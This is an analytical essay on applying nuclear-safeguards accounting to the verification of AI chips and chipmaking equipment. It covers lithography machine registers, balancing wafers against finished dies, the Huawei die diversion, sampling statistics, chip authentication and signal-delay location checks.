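ASML also services and upgrades its machines after selling them. This work, on machines of all types, brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. Anyone who hid an EUV machine would have to manage without ASML's engineers, spare parts and software updates. The machine might not run for long, but an inspectorate should not rely on this, because a determined state could try the methods ASML uses to keep machines from the early 1990s running, such as redesigning obsolete electronics and reverse-engineering old components.

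### How soon would a hidden machine matter?

Suppose a state did hide one EUV machine. The counterpart of conversion time is the time it would need to produce a significant quantity of chips. Take that quantity to be 10,000 chips of the H100 class, which could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. The machine's output is:

good dies per day = (exposures per day ÷ EUV exposures per wafer) × good dies per wafer

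ASML rates its current standard machine at 220 wafers an hour, or 5,280 exposures a day. The website Live in the Future gives 10 to 14 EUV layers for a processor made with TSMC's N5 process, and a similar number for the process behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the hidden machine managed half the rated exposures, or 2,640 a day, and each wafer needed 14, it could handle about 190 wafers a day. At 30 good dies per wafer, that would be 5,700 dies a day, and the state would have printed its 10,000 in less than two days.

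Almost all the delay therefore comes from the other steps. If the wafers take six months to become finished chips and the training run takes another 29 days, about seven months pass between the first exposure and 10^25 FLOP. A state that rushed its wafers through might need only four months. Both figures fall within the IAEA's conversion time for low-enriched uranium of three to twelve months. Quarterly visits to the machines would probably be enough, whereas detecting a theft of finished chips could require monthly visits or continuous monitoring.

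The estimate leaves out the time needed to install the machine and build a factory around it. The state would also need DUV machines for the remaining layers, etching and coating equipment, a clean room, and a supply of memory for the finished chips. Inspectors trying to find a missing EUV machine would therefore look for a chip factory that processes nearly 6,000 wafers a month, which is much harder to conceal than the machine alone.

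However, a missing machine is worse than a missing fuel assembly, because an assembly yields its plutonium only once. At 5,700 dies a day, the machine would produce about two million a year, or 200 times the significant quantity assumed here. In this respect it resembles an enrichment plant more than a stock of uranium.

### Older machines and loose parts

DUV machines are far more numerous. ASML sold 374 in 2024 and 279 in 2025. It estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so the world's stock must number in the thousands. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon have sold machines too. An inspectorate could leave out most of these and concentrate on immersion machines. ASML sold 131 of those in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and has capacity for about 130 this year.

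Immersion machines can make advanced chips by multiple patterning. The chipmaker splits the pattern for one fine layer into two or more coarser patterns and prints them in turn, which places the finished lines closer together than a single exposure could. This takes more masks and steps, and it tends to spoil more dies. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has used the technique to make AI chips for Huawei.

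If each of the 14 EUV exposures in the earlier estimate becomes four DUV exposures, and each wafer yields only 10 good dies, one immersion machine making the same 2,640 exposures a day would produce about 470 good dies a day and need three weeks to print 10,000. The chips might also be weaker, in which case the state would need more of them. But three weeks is short compared with the months of processing that follow, so slowness is a poor reason to leave immersion machines out of the count.

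Immersion machines are individually no harder to count than EUV machines, but there are many more of them and they change hands. ASML (2026) reported selling 38 used lithography systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025, and owners can also sell to each other. About a third of the units ASML sold in 2025 went to China. According to Tom's Hardware, owners there have reportedly upgraded some older DUV machines through the grey market. ASML's records would therefore be a less complete check on immersion machines than on EUV machines.

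Even legitimate upgrades can increase production capacity without changing the number of machines. In 2025, ASML upgraded EUV machines in its customers' factories to process 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the previous model can. An inspectorate would therefore have to record each machine's configuration as well as its serial number.

Parts are even harder to track than whole machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relayed a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses lenses from Zeiss, a German optics company that sells them only to ASML. The lenses presumably came from older ASML machines or from the trade in spare parts. Inspectors who counted only whole machines could miss such a transfer. In the IAEA's terms, a machine without its lens would be a partial defect. To detect one, inspectors would have to number the most important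 modules, such as the optics and the light source, and check that they were still inside.

### A second manufacturer

ASML's records can be used to check every state's declaration only while ASML has no competitor, and China is trying to develop one. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the country had begun producing its own immersion machines. The target is five machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) described in September how Huawei had become a central organiser of the effort, backing suppliers and connecting them with chipmakers such as SMIC.

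China's EUV work is less advanced. James reported in August that the country had a prototype that had not yet made any chips. In October, Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt EUV light source with 90% domestic components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes it as years away from viability. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts.

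For the next few years, ASML's records will probably cover every EUV machine that can make chips in quantity. After that, inspectors would need similar access to the Chinese manufacturer. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of designated former missile plants, and could weigh and sometimes x-ray any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. A complete EUV machine would be hard to get past such a gate, but a crate of mirrors would be easier. Gate monitoring would also miss any factory the state had not declared.

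### How treaties handle equipment

Nuclear rules treat production equipment differently from nuclear material. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states may supply other countries with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce fissile material only if safeguards apply to that material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, keeps a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers this requirement for safeguards. Annex II of the Additional Protocol contains a similar list. States with the protocol in force report their exports of these items to the IAEA every quarter, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm them.

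These reports show where equipment went, but the IAEA does not use them to close a balance. No general rule requires a state to show each year that it still has every centrifuge it has bought or built. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was an exception, because it allowed inspectors to number and count the rotor tubes and bellows of Iran's centrifuges. Iran stopped this monitoring in February 2021, and the IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the stock. Lithography machines are much easier to find again than rotor tubes, but a register of them would also depend on uninterrupted access.

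Governments already control exports of lithography machines. In November 2025, the EU added immersion DUV machines to its control list, so exporting one from any member state now requires a licence. The Netherlands already required one. A licence identifies the first foreign buyer but does not show where the machine is ten years later.

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats manufacturing equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips between member states would have a presumption of approval, and the treaty's technical body would track them. Sales of equipment for making AI chips would have no such presumption, and each would need approval by consensus from the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The Council would assess the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Sales of chips or equipment to non-members would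 have a presumption of denial.

The drafters give a good reason for the difference. AI chips are useful for only a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity can keep producing them for many. The drafters are especially concerned about a state that joins the treaty, builds a chip industry as a member, and then withdraws. The long working lives of ASML's machines support this argument. Article VIII of the draft would also restrict research into making better AI chips, which could cover a member's own EUV programme.

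Article VI is a weaker basis for item accountancy. The draft requires states to register their larger groups of AI chips but not their lithography machines, although its authors name EUV machines among the inputs worth monitoring. It also leaves sales of "non-AI" advanced chipmaking equipment between members unrestricted. That distinction does not work for lithography, because a chipmaker can use the same EUV machine for phone processors and AI chips by changing the masks. The treaty's annex would have to cover every machine capable of printing AI chips, whatever its owner said it was for. Even then, inspectors could account for every machine without knowing which chips it had printed.

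## Can wafers be balanced from factory input to finished dies?

Inspectors have to track silicon wafers to learn what a lithography machine has printed. Chip factories, or fabs, carry wafers in sealed pods, usually 25 at a time. Each wafer has its own number, so the factory's software can record every step it goes through. Some wafers break, and fabs scrap others when a step goes wrong.

After the last layer is added, a test machine presses fine needles onto each die, runs signals through it and records whether it works. Workers then stick the wafer to a sheet of tape in a metal frame and saw the wafer into separate dies. The tape holds the dies in place while a robot picks off the good ones and leaves the rejects behind.

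For most AI chips, the packaging plant places the logic dies, which do the computing, beside stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both sit on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies with eight memory stacks, according to the research group Epoch AI. If a bond fails, the plant usually loses the whole package. The plant tests the finished chips again.

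| Step | What inspectors could count | What becomes scrap |
|---|---|---|
| Fab | Numbered wafers | Broken and spoiled wafers |
| Wafer test | Places on each wafer, marked pass or fail | Nothing yet, because failed dies stay on the wafer |
| Dicing | Dies on each tape frame | Rejects, and dies that crack under the saw |
| Bonding and packaging | Logic dies, memory stacks, interposers | Failed packages, with good parts locked inside |
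| Final test | Packaged chips | Chips that fail or run too slowly |

### Why a fab resembles a fuel plant

A wafer is an item because it has a number and stays in one piece until it is sawn into dies. But a fab is not an item facility, because an item facility must leave its items unaltered. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* describes bulk plants as places where operators can split or combine quantities of material and change its form. A fab and its dicing line turn one wafer into about 60 dies, and a packaging plant combines two dies and eight memory stacks into one chip. Both fit that description of a bulk plant, even though neither handles powder.

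The closest nuclear parallel is a plant that makes reactor fuel. Uranium arrives in containers, passes through the process as gas, powder and pellets, and leaves as numbered fuel assemblies. At some of these plants the IAEA sets up three material balance areas: a store for incoming containers, the process hall, and a store for finished assemblies. Inspectors count items in the two stores and calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) only for the hall, which keeps the hall's measurement errors out of the other accounts. A chip inspectorate could copy this layout, with one store for blank wafers, another for good dies, and a process area between them that covers every step from the first layer to the sawing of wafers into dies.

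Cheating is easier with wafers than with uranium in one respect. Uranium is already sensitive when it reaches a fuel plant, but a blank wafer is an ordinary commodity that could just as well become a phone processor. An operator could process wafers without recording them. The IAEA calls the equivalent at fuel plants "undeclared feed" and lists it as a diversion strategy. Inspectors could look for extra wafers by checking the lithography machines' exposure counts. At 14 EUV exposures per wafer, 10,000 wafers a month need 140,000 exposures, and 100 secret wafers would add 1,400. The check is crude because fabs repeat faulty exposures, and a repeat rate of 1% would produce the same excess.

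### What one percentage point can hide

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month. That is under 4% of the world's supply of advanced wafers, which Epoch AI puts at 3.2 to 3.5 million over about a year. With room for 60 large dies on each wafer, the fab produces 600,000 candidates a month. Yield is the share that works:

good dies = wafers × candidates per wafer × yield

At a yield of 50%, the fab makes 300,000 good dies a month. If the operator reports 49% and inspectors cannot tell the difference, it could divert 6,000 good dies a month undetected. If each die counts as one H100-class chip, a state would have the significant quantity of 10,000, weighing about 14 kg in total, in less than two months.

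An outsider would struggle to prove that 49% was false. If defects land on the wafer at random, yield follows from their density D and the area A of the die:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Defects reduce yield most on large dies. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would have a yield of only 12% on an 800 mm² die. For the large die in this example, a 50% yield means about 0.087 defects per square centimetre, and a rise of just 3% in that density lowers the yield by a full percentage point. Defect density can easily drift by that much as machines wear and engineers adjust the process.

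Chance adds very little uncertainty to the number of working dies. If every die independently had a 50% chance of working, the standard deviation over 600,000 dies would be about 390, or 0.06 percentage points of yield. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing the fab's true average yield that month.

### A doubt about records

The operator knows that average exactly, and here the comparison with nuclear bulk plants starts to fail. At a reprocessing plant, neither the operator nor the inspector can measure the plutonium exactly, even if both are honest. In a fab, a machine has tested every die and logged the result, and no dies are left behind in the pipes as plutonium can be. Inspectors doubt the log only because the operator keeps it, and they can reduce that doubt by getting more access.

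They may not need the yield figure at all. After the robot has picked the good dies, each tape frame still holds the rejects in their original places, with a gap for every die that has gone:

gaps + rejects = 60

Inspectors could count the gaps and compare the total with the number of good dies that reached the next store. The difference should be zero, as it should be for fuel assemblies. An operator who took 300,000 dies and reported 294,000 would need to fill the 6,000 extra gaps with dummies. The declared rejects would then number 306,000, including the 6,000 dummies. Inspectors who examined 118 rejects a month, or about four a day, would have a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy, according to the IAEA's sampling formula.

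A careful cheat would avoid dummies and could instead mark good dies as failures, leave them on the tape and collect them from the scrap later. Retesting 118 rejects would expose this too, but inspectors would need the test program, which reveals a lot about the design. Even the fab may not know that much about the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, noted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts could bar chipmakers from analysing a customer's design file.

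If inspectors count the rejected dies and watch a machine crush them, it no longer matters whether any of them worked. Crushing also removes dies that partly work, which might fail the maker's test but still be very useful to a government that can't buy any. Chip companies routinely switch off a die's faulty blocks and sell it anyway, and Nvidia's H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die.

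Wafers that never reach the tester are harder to account for. If the fab writes off 1% of its wafers as broken, that is 100 wafers a month, which would have yielded 3,000 good dies. Inspectors would have to see the pieces. A whole 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so they could weigh the fragments as well as look for the wafer's number.

### Mailboxes and surprise visits

Inspectors can't watch every saw and crusher. The IAEA has the same problem at fuel plants, where material passes through between scheduled visits, and deals with it by combining prompt declarations with random inspections at short notice. In these "mailbox declarations", the operator reports receipts and shipments, normally on the day they happen, and so commits to the figures before knowing whether anyone will come to check them. The operator must also hold the material for an agreed minimum time before using it, so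 that inspectors have a chance to select any batch.

A fab could submit each day's test results and list of broken wafers in the same way, and keep the tape frames and fragments for two weeks before destroying them. The retention time and the frequency of visits would then determine how much inspectors see. If visits come at random, the chance that none occurs while a given frame is still in store is

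chance of no visit = e^(−retention time ÷ average interval between visits)

With one visit a week on average, 14% of frames would reach the crusher before inspectors had access to them. With one a month, 63% would, and the inspectorate would have to send someone to witness the crushing or ask for a longer retention time. The visits also have to be truly random. If inspectors made exactly one visit per calendar month, an operator could cheat safely from the end of that visit until the end of the month.

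A chipmaker that falsified its yields would also need the engineers who work to improve them to stay silent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and list chip production among the things these methods could help verify.

### Packaging and memory

Dies that leave a fab secretly still need memory and a packaging line, so inspectors could measure again at both points. In the example, 300,000 good dies would go into 150,000 packages of the Blackwell type, together with 1.2 million memory stacks. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei's chips. At that yield, 30,000 packages containing 60,000 good dies would fail each month. An error of one percentage point in the estimated yield could hide 1,500 packages, or 3,000 dies. Inspectors would need to witness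 the destruction of scrap here as well, though a failed package is at least large and hard to take apart.

Memory shipments offer an independent check. The 6,000 dies hidden each month would make 3,000 packages, which would need 24,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Two or three companies dominate the supply of this memory, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. An inspectorate could compare what those companies ship with what the declared packaging plants receive, and ask about any stacks that went elsewhere.

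Recent history suggests that one way around this check is to buy early. News of planned US controls on HBM leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024, according to the think tank IFP, and Huawei used the time to stock up. Epoch AI starts from 13 million stacks accumulated before the controls and assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which would be enough for 1.3 million chips at eight stacks each. A ledger opened afterwards would not include any of those stacks.

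The other is to do without HBM. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, about half of its estimated AI chip output for the year. Epoch AI thinks this model probably uses cheaper, slower memory. The chip is less capable at tasks that need fast memory, but inspectors who identified AI chips by their HBM would miss it.

### The dies that reached Huawei

The largest known diversion of AI hardware took place before the chips were packaged. US sanctions had cut Huawei off from TSMC. TechSpot, citing a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, reported that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC as its own. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024 after discovering that the die it had been making was part of Huawei's Ascend 910 series. South China Morning Post reported that TSMC could face a $1 billion fine.

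Estimates of the number of dies differ by almost half:

- More than 2 million, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank whose findings appear in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).
- Almost 3 million, according to the researcher Lennart Heim, whom TechSpot cites.
- 2.9 million, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. This would be enough for 800,000 of Huawei's 910B chips, which use one die, and about 1.05 million of the 910C, which uses two.

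IFP also gives a figure of over 3 million, but it covers dies TSMC made for Chinese companies' AI work in general, and only some of those dies broke US rules.

Each 910C contains two dies and reportedly has about 60% of an H100's performance when running models. At an 80% packaging yield, 2 to 2.9 million dies would amount to roughly 480,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 48 to 70 times the 10,000 chips used here as a significant quantity. The operator in the example, who hides 6,000 dies a month behind a false yield figure, would need 40 years to collect 2.9 million.

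Dies also last well in storage. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), described Huawei's stock as a die bank. The stock supplied production through 2024 and 2025, and The Decoder reported that the analysts expected it to run out within nine months. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its stockpile in 2026. A state can therefore gather dies for years and package them once it has the memory chips to go with them.

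A wafer balance at TSMC would not have caught any of this, because the lie was about where the dies were going. TSMC had sold them to a customer and could account for all of them, so the MUF would have been zero. Nuclear inspectors look for false shipments by transit matching, which compares what the sender says it shipped with what the receiver says arrived. Here they would have had to ask which packaging plant received Sophgo's dies and what product came out of it. This check seems more valuable than a precise yield figure and is less intrusive.

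The US Bureau of Industry and Security identified a similar weak point in its January 2025 rule, warning that dies are at risk when the chipmaker does not control the packaging. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, the threshold that served as a warning sign, then have another company build it into a more powerful product. The rule therefore presumes that advanced dies need an export licence unless an approved designer or packaging company is involved, or the finished chip passes certain technical tests. For some designers, the fab must also give the US government information about their chips, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

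On 19 November 2026, the agency narrowed how chipmakers and packaging companies can clear chips from designers who lack this approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TSMC can no longer rely on its own check of a Chinese customer's design. It has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a licence, and now checks packaging companies and shipping routes more closely, as AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported. These measures screen customers before a sale but don't require anyone to count the dies afterwards. TSMC has warned that it cannot guarantee where its chips end up, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee*.

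### Proposals for an international system

The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It go further and recommend monitoring the production of HBM and logic dies and every later step, including packaging, testing and server assembly. They argue this is feasible because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. The notes don't specify the smallest diversion that monitoring should catch. Their case also depends on the industry staying concentrated. SemiAnalysis expected China's SMIC to reach nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, five times the output of the fab in the example.

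Scher and Thiergart treat fab monitoring as one way to locate AI chips from the start, before cameras or on-chip devices take over. By their rough estimates, most of the verification methods they survey need years of research first, but inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. They include tracking the chip supply chain among the measures that governments must begin early. Inspectors would need little new technology to witness the destruction of scrap and count tape frames, so access to the fabs is probably the greater obstacle.

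If monitoring production proves infeasible, the treaty notes suggest banning new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to confirm that they were making only other kinds of chip, but they would no longer need to balance wafers against finished dies, because even one wafer of AI dies would be a violation, whatever its yield.

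## Can AI chips be counted one by one?

Inspectors can count individual items again once a packaging plant has joined the dies and memory into a finished chip. A data-centre chip stays in one piece for its whole working life and already has a serial number from its maker. The count should match the records exactly, as it should for fuel assemblies.

To use item accountancy for AI chips, inspectors would need a register that follows each chip from its final test to its destruction. The maker would open an entry for every chip that passed, recording its serial number, model, speed, first owner and public cryptographic key. The maker would also fix a matching private key, which is a secret number, in the chip's circuits. The chip could use the private key to sign messages without revealing it. When a chip changed hands, the seller and the buyer would each report the transfer, and the inspectorate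 would compare the reports. When a chip failed, its entry would stay open until an inspector had confirmed its destruction.

If a data centre has 100,000 chips on the register and a full inventory finds 99,990, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is ten chips, and the register identifies which ten.

Nuclear operators already submit a similar document, the physical inventory listing, which itemises all the nuclear material in an area. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes that companies confidentially submit a counterpart for data centres, listing chips, host processors, memory, networking hardware and cooling systems. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists.

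A chip register can be useful without recording what each chip computes. Aarne and Petrie (2025) give three reasons in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Inspectors could select individual chips and check them for tampering, governments would know whom to hold responsible for a violation, and large stocks of unprotected chips would be easier to notice. They also suggest that chips log when they are switched on and off. Moving a chip to another building requires unplugging it, so the owner would have to explain every gap in the log.

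### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips instead of all 100,000. The table gives the number of checks the IAEA's formula requires, assuming inspectors recognise every missing or fake chip they select.

| Missing chips to detect | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 7 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 230 |
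| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 |
| 16 | 1,385 | 4,240 | 13,404 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |

Inspectors would need 230 checks for a 90% chance of detecting that 1,000 chips are missing, but 13,404 checks if the goal were to detect 16 missing chips, the MIRI draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored site. At ten minutes per check, each inventory would take about 38 hours for the goal of 1,000 and more than 2,200 hours for the goal of 16, which is over a year's work for one person. The amount of work that sampling requires therefore depends on the significant quantity that governments choose.

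A state could also spread its theft over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let many data centres act as one, so a few chips from each site might together be enough for a large training run. Spreading the theft doesn't help the state avoid detection if inspectors check the same share of chips at every site. If a state takes ten chips from each of 100 sites that hold 100,000 chips apiece, inspectors who check 230 chips per site still have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, although the total number of checks rises to 23,000.

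Large thefts are also easier to detect than small ones when the test is imperfect. Suppose each check of a fake has an independent 50% chance of recognising it. With 230 checks, the chance of detecting at least one of 1,000 fakes falls to 68%, but doubling the number of checks restores it to 90%. More checks would not help if every fake passed the test for the same reason.

Seals could make the goal of 16 more practical. If each rack holds 72 chips, as in Nvidia's NVL72 systems, the site has about 1,389 racks. Inspectors could check the seal on every rack and sample chips only from those that had been opened. But technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts. If 5% of the chips fail each year and each failure means opening one rack, about a quarter of the racks will be opened in a given month. Inspectors who visited monthly would then need about 3,500 checks instead of 13,404.

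Yonadav Shavit published the first calculation of this kind for AI chips in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The aim was to find chips used in a forbidden training run, rather than missing chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, and inspectors would later retrieve the snapshots from a random sample of chips. A large run leaves traces on many chips, so a small sample is likely to include one of them. The proposal also required governments to monitor the chip supply chain, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

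Later researchers have put more emphasis on locating the chips and securing the hardware that reports on them. Scher and Thiergart begin with physical counts and cameras, which work on existing chips. Aarne and Petrie would move the monitoring from the chip's own software to a separate security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They would also have testers sample the production line, examining perhaps one finished device in every 1,000, including by imaging its circuits. This would give testers a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Examining 2.3 devices per 1,000 would raise that chance to 90%.

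### Telling a working chip from a dummy

Reading serial numbers is not enough to verify a count of AI chips, because a weak chip could carry the label of a strong one, and a block of metal under a cooling plate could pass for a chip that is switched off. Nuclear inspectors can measure the radiation from a fuel assembly with a detector, but chips emit nothing that identifies them.

Inspectors could use the key in the chip for a procedure called challenge and response:

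1. The inspector sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The inspector checks the signature against the public key in the register.

The number has to be new each time, or the operator could replay an old answer. A correct signature shows that the private key was used, but not that the chip in front of the inspector used it. A dummy could forward the number over a network to the real chip in another building and pass back the answer. To rule this out, inspectors could disconnect the server and shield it from radio signals during the test.

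Inspectors could also give the chip a job that only a powerful chip can finish quickly. Multiplying two square matrices with 40,000 rows each takes about 1.3 × 10^14 operations. An H100-class chip needs about a third of a second at 40% utilisation, and a chip a tenth as fast needs more than three seconds. Checking the result takes only about 10^10 operations, so the inspector doesn't need an equally powerful machine. If C is supposed to be the product of A and B, the inspector picks a random column of numbers r and compares C × r with A × (B × r). A wrong answer will almost certainly fail this check. The speed test would expose a dummy or a relabelled weak chip even if it contained a stolen key.

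Stolen keys are still the main weakness of remote checks. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location, and they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chips need not be impossible to break into as long as a break-in leaves evidence, which is also the principle behind IAEA seals. That seems right for chips that inspectors may physically examine. But an inspectorate that only communicates with a chip over the internet can't see tampering on its casing, so remote checks would still need to be supplemented with some visits.

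### Chips borrowed for an inspection

If inspectors only counted chips, a state could remove chips from one site and replace them with chips from another before each visit. Authentication prevents this because a chip registered at site B cannot produce the signature of a chip missing from site A. The state would have to return the original chip, which it could still do if it knew when inspectors were coming.

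Inspectors can make this harder by arriving at random and at short notice. For chips without keys, they would also need simultaneous inspections, in which separate teams visit, on the same day, all of a state's sites that hold the same model of chip. At ten minutes per check, 230 checks at each site would take one inspector about five days, so covering 20 sites in a day would take about 100 inspectors. For chips that have keys and a network connection, an inspectorate could send a challenge to every registered chip in the country within the same minute, but it would then need to know where the replies came from.

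### Locating a chip by signal delay

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a challenge and receives the signed answer t milliseconds later, the signal has travelled out and back in that time, so

distance to the chip ≤ 100 km × t

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is there too. A response after two milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond. Slow equipment and indirect cable routes can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a fast response is good evidence that the chip is near. A slow response may only mean that the network is busy. Comparing the chip's response times to several servers narrows down its location.

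The think tank IAPS concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that companies could soon verify where chips are using software alone, probably for less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It considers the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Another document with the same title, which draws on interviews with seven professors, gives a median error of under 100 km, citing 2022 research by Katharina Kohls and colleagues. That is usually good enough to tell Singapore from China, but of little use near a border or for telling whether a chip has moved to a warehouse across town. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of the method on H100s.

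The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in October 2026. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. *Tracking AI Chips* assessed whether physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

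The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. Feldgoise still acknowledges that pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. Location checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

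CSET asked how the United States could enforce its export controls, mostly against smugglers. A treaty inspectorate would face governments, which have far better means of extracting keys, so pings may compare less favourably under a treaty.

A chip that does not respond may have failed, be in storage, or be on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for security, but it may also be in a secret data centre. Suppose 98,000 of the 100,000 chips respond from the right place. If inspectors trust those responses, they need to look for missing chips only among the other 2,000. Detecting 16 missing chips with 90% probability then takes 269 physical checks instead of 13,404. This works only if nobody has stolen the keys of the chips that responded, so inspectors would have to check some of those in person too.

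Critics also object that a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. The objection about use is strong if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese companies, which can rent it abroad. It matters less for a chip register, which only has to establish that a chip is still where its owner declared it. Inspectors would have to verify what the chip computes by other means.

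### US law and Nvidia's software

The United States does not yet require companies to track AI chips after export, but Congress is close to changing that. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's approval was the last needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

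One of the added bills is the Chip Security Act. As Faisal describes it, companies that export advanced AI chips would have to track the chips' locations or monitor inventories of them under Commerce Department rules. The draft offers a choice of facility inspections, company attestations or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Of these, an attestation is only the company's own statement, so it would add nothing to a declaration inspectors already had.

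*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it would accept "periodic" audits, which need not be random. Rehman objects that companies could remove incriminating equipment before an expected visit. The Commerce Department could fix this by insisting on short notice. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, says the bill explicitly does not require kill switches or geofencing. The Act could therefore help to find a diverted chip but would not oblige anyone to disable it.

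Public statements conflict on whether tracking is possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm this. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect.

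Nvidia already has some of the necessary software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. It may not be secure enough, however, because inventory management software was among the methods that fell short of CSET's security criteria.

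An international inspectorate could build on these systems, but they cover only part of what it would need to count. The Act applies only to exported chips, so it leaves out the large stocks inside the United States and the chips that Huawei makes for the Chinese market. The reports would also go to the US government, and China would probably not accept American software as proof of where American chips are.

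### Failed chips, older chips and gaming cards

At a failure rate of 5% a year, a site with 100,000 chips retires about 14 a day. The draft treaty would allow only slightly more than that at an unmonitored site, so an operator who reported working chips as broken could exceed the limit within two days. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Inspectors could also test a sample first to check that the chips are broken. If 1,000 of the 5,000 chips retired in a year still worked, 12 tests would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 16 worked, the same chance would take 671 tests. Chips sent for repair need checking too, because a chip on its way back to the manufacturer has left one account and not yet entered another.

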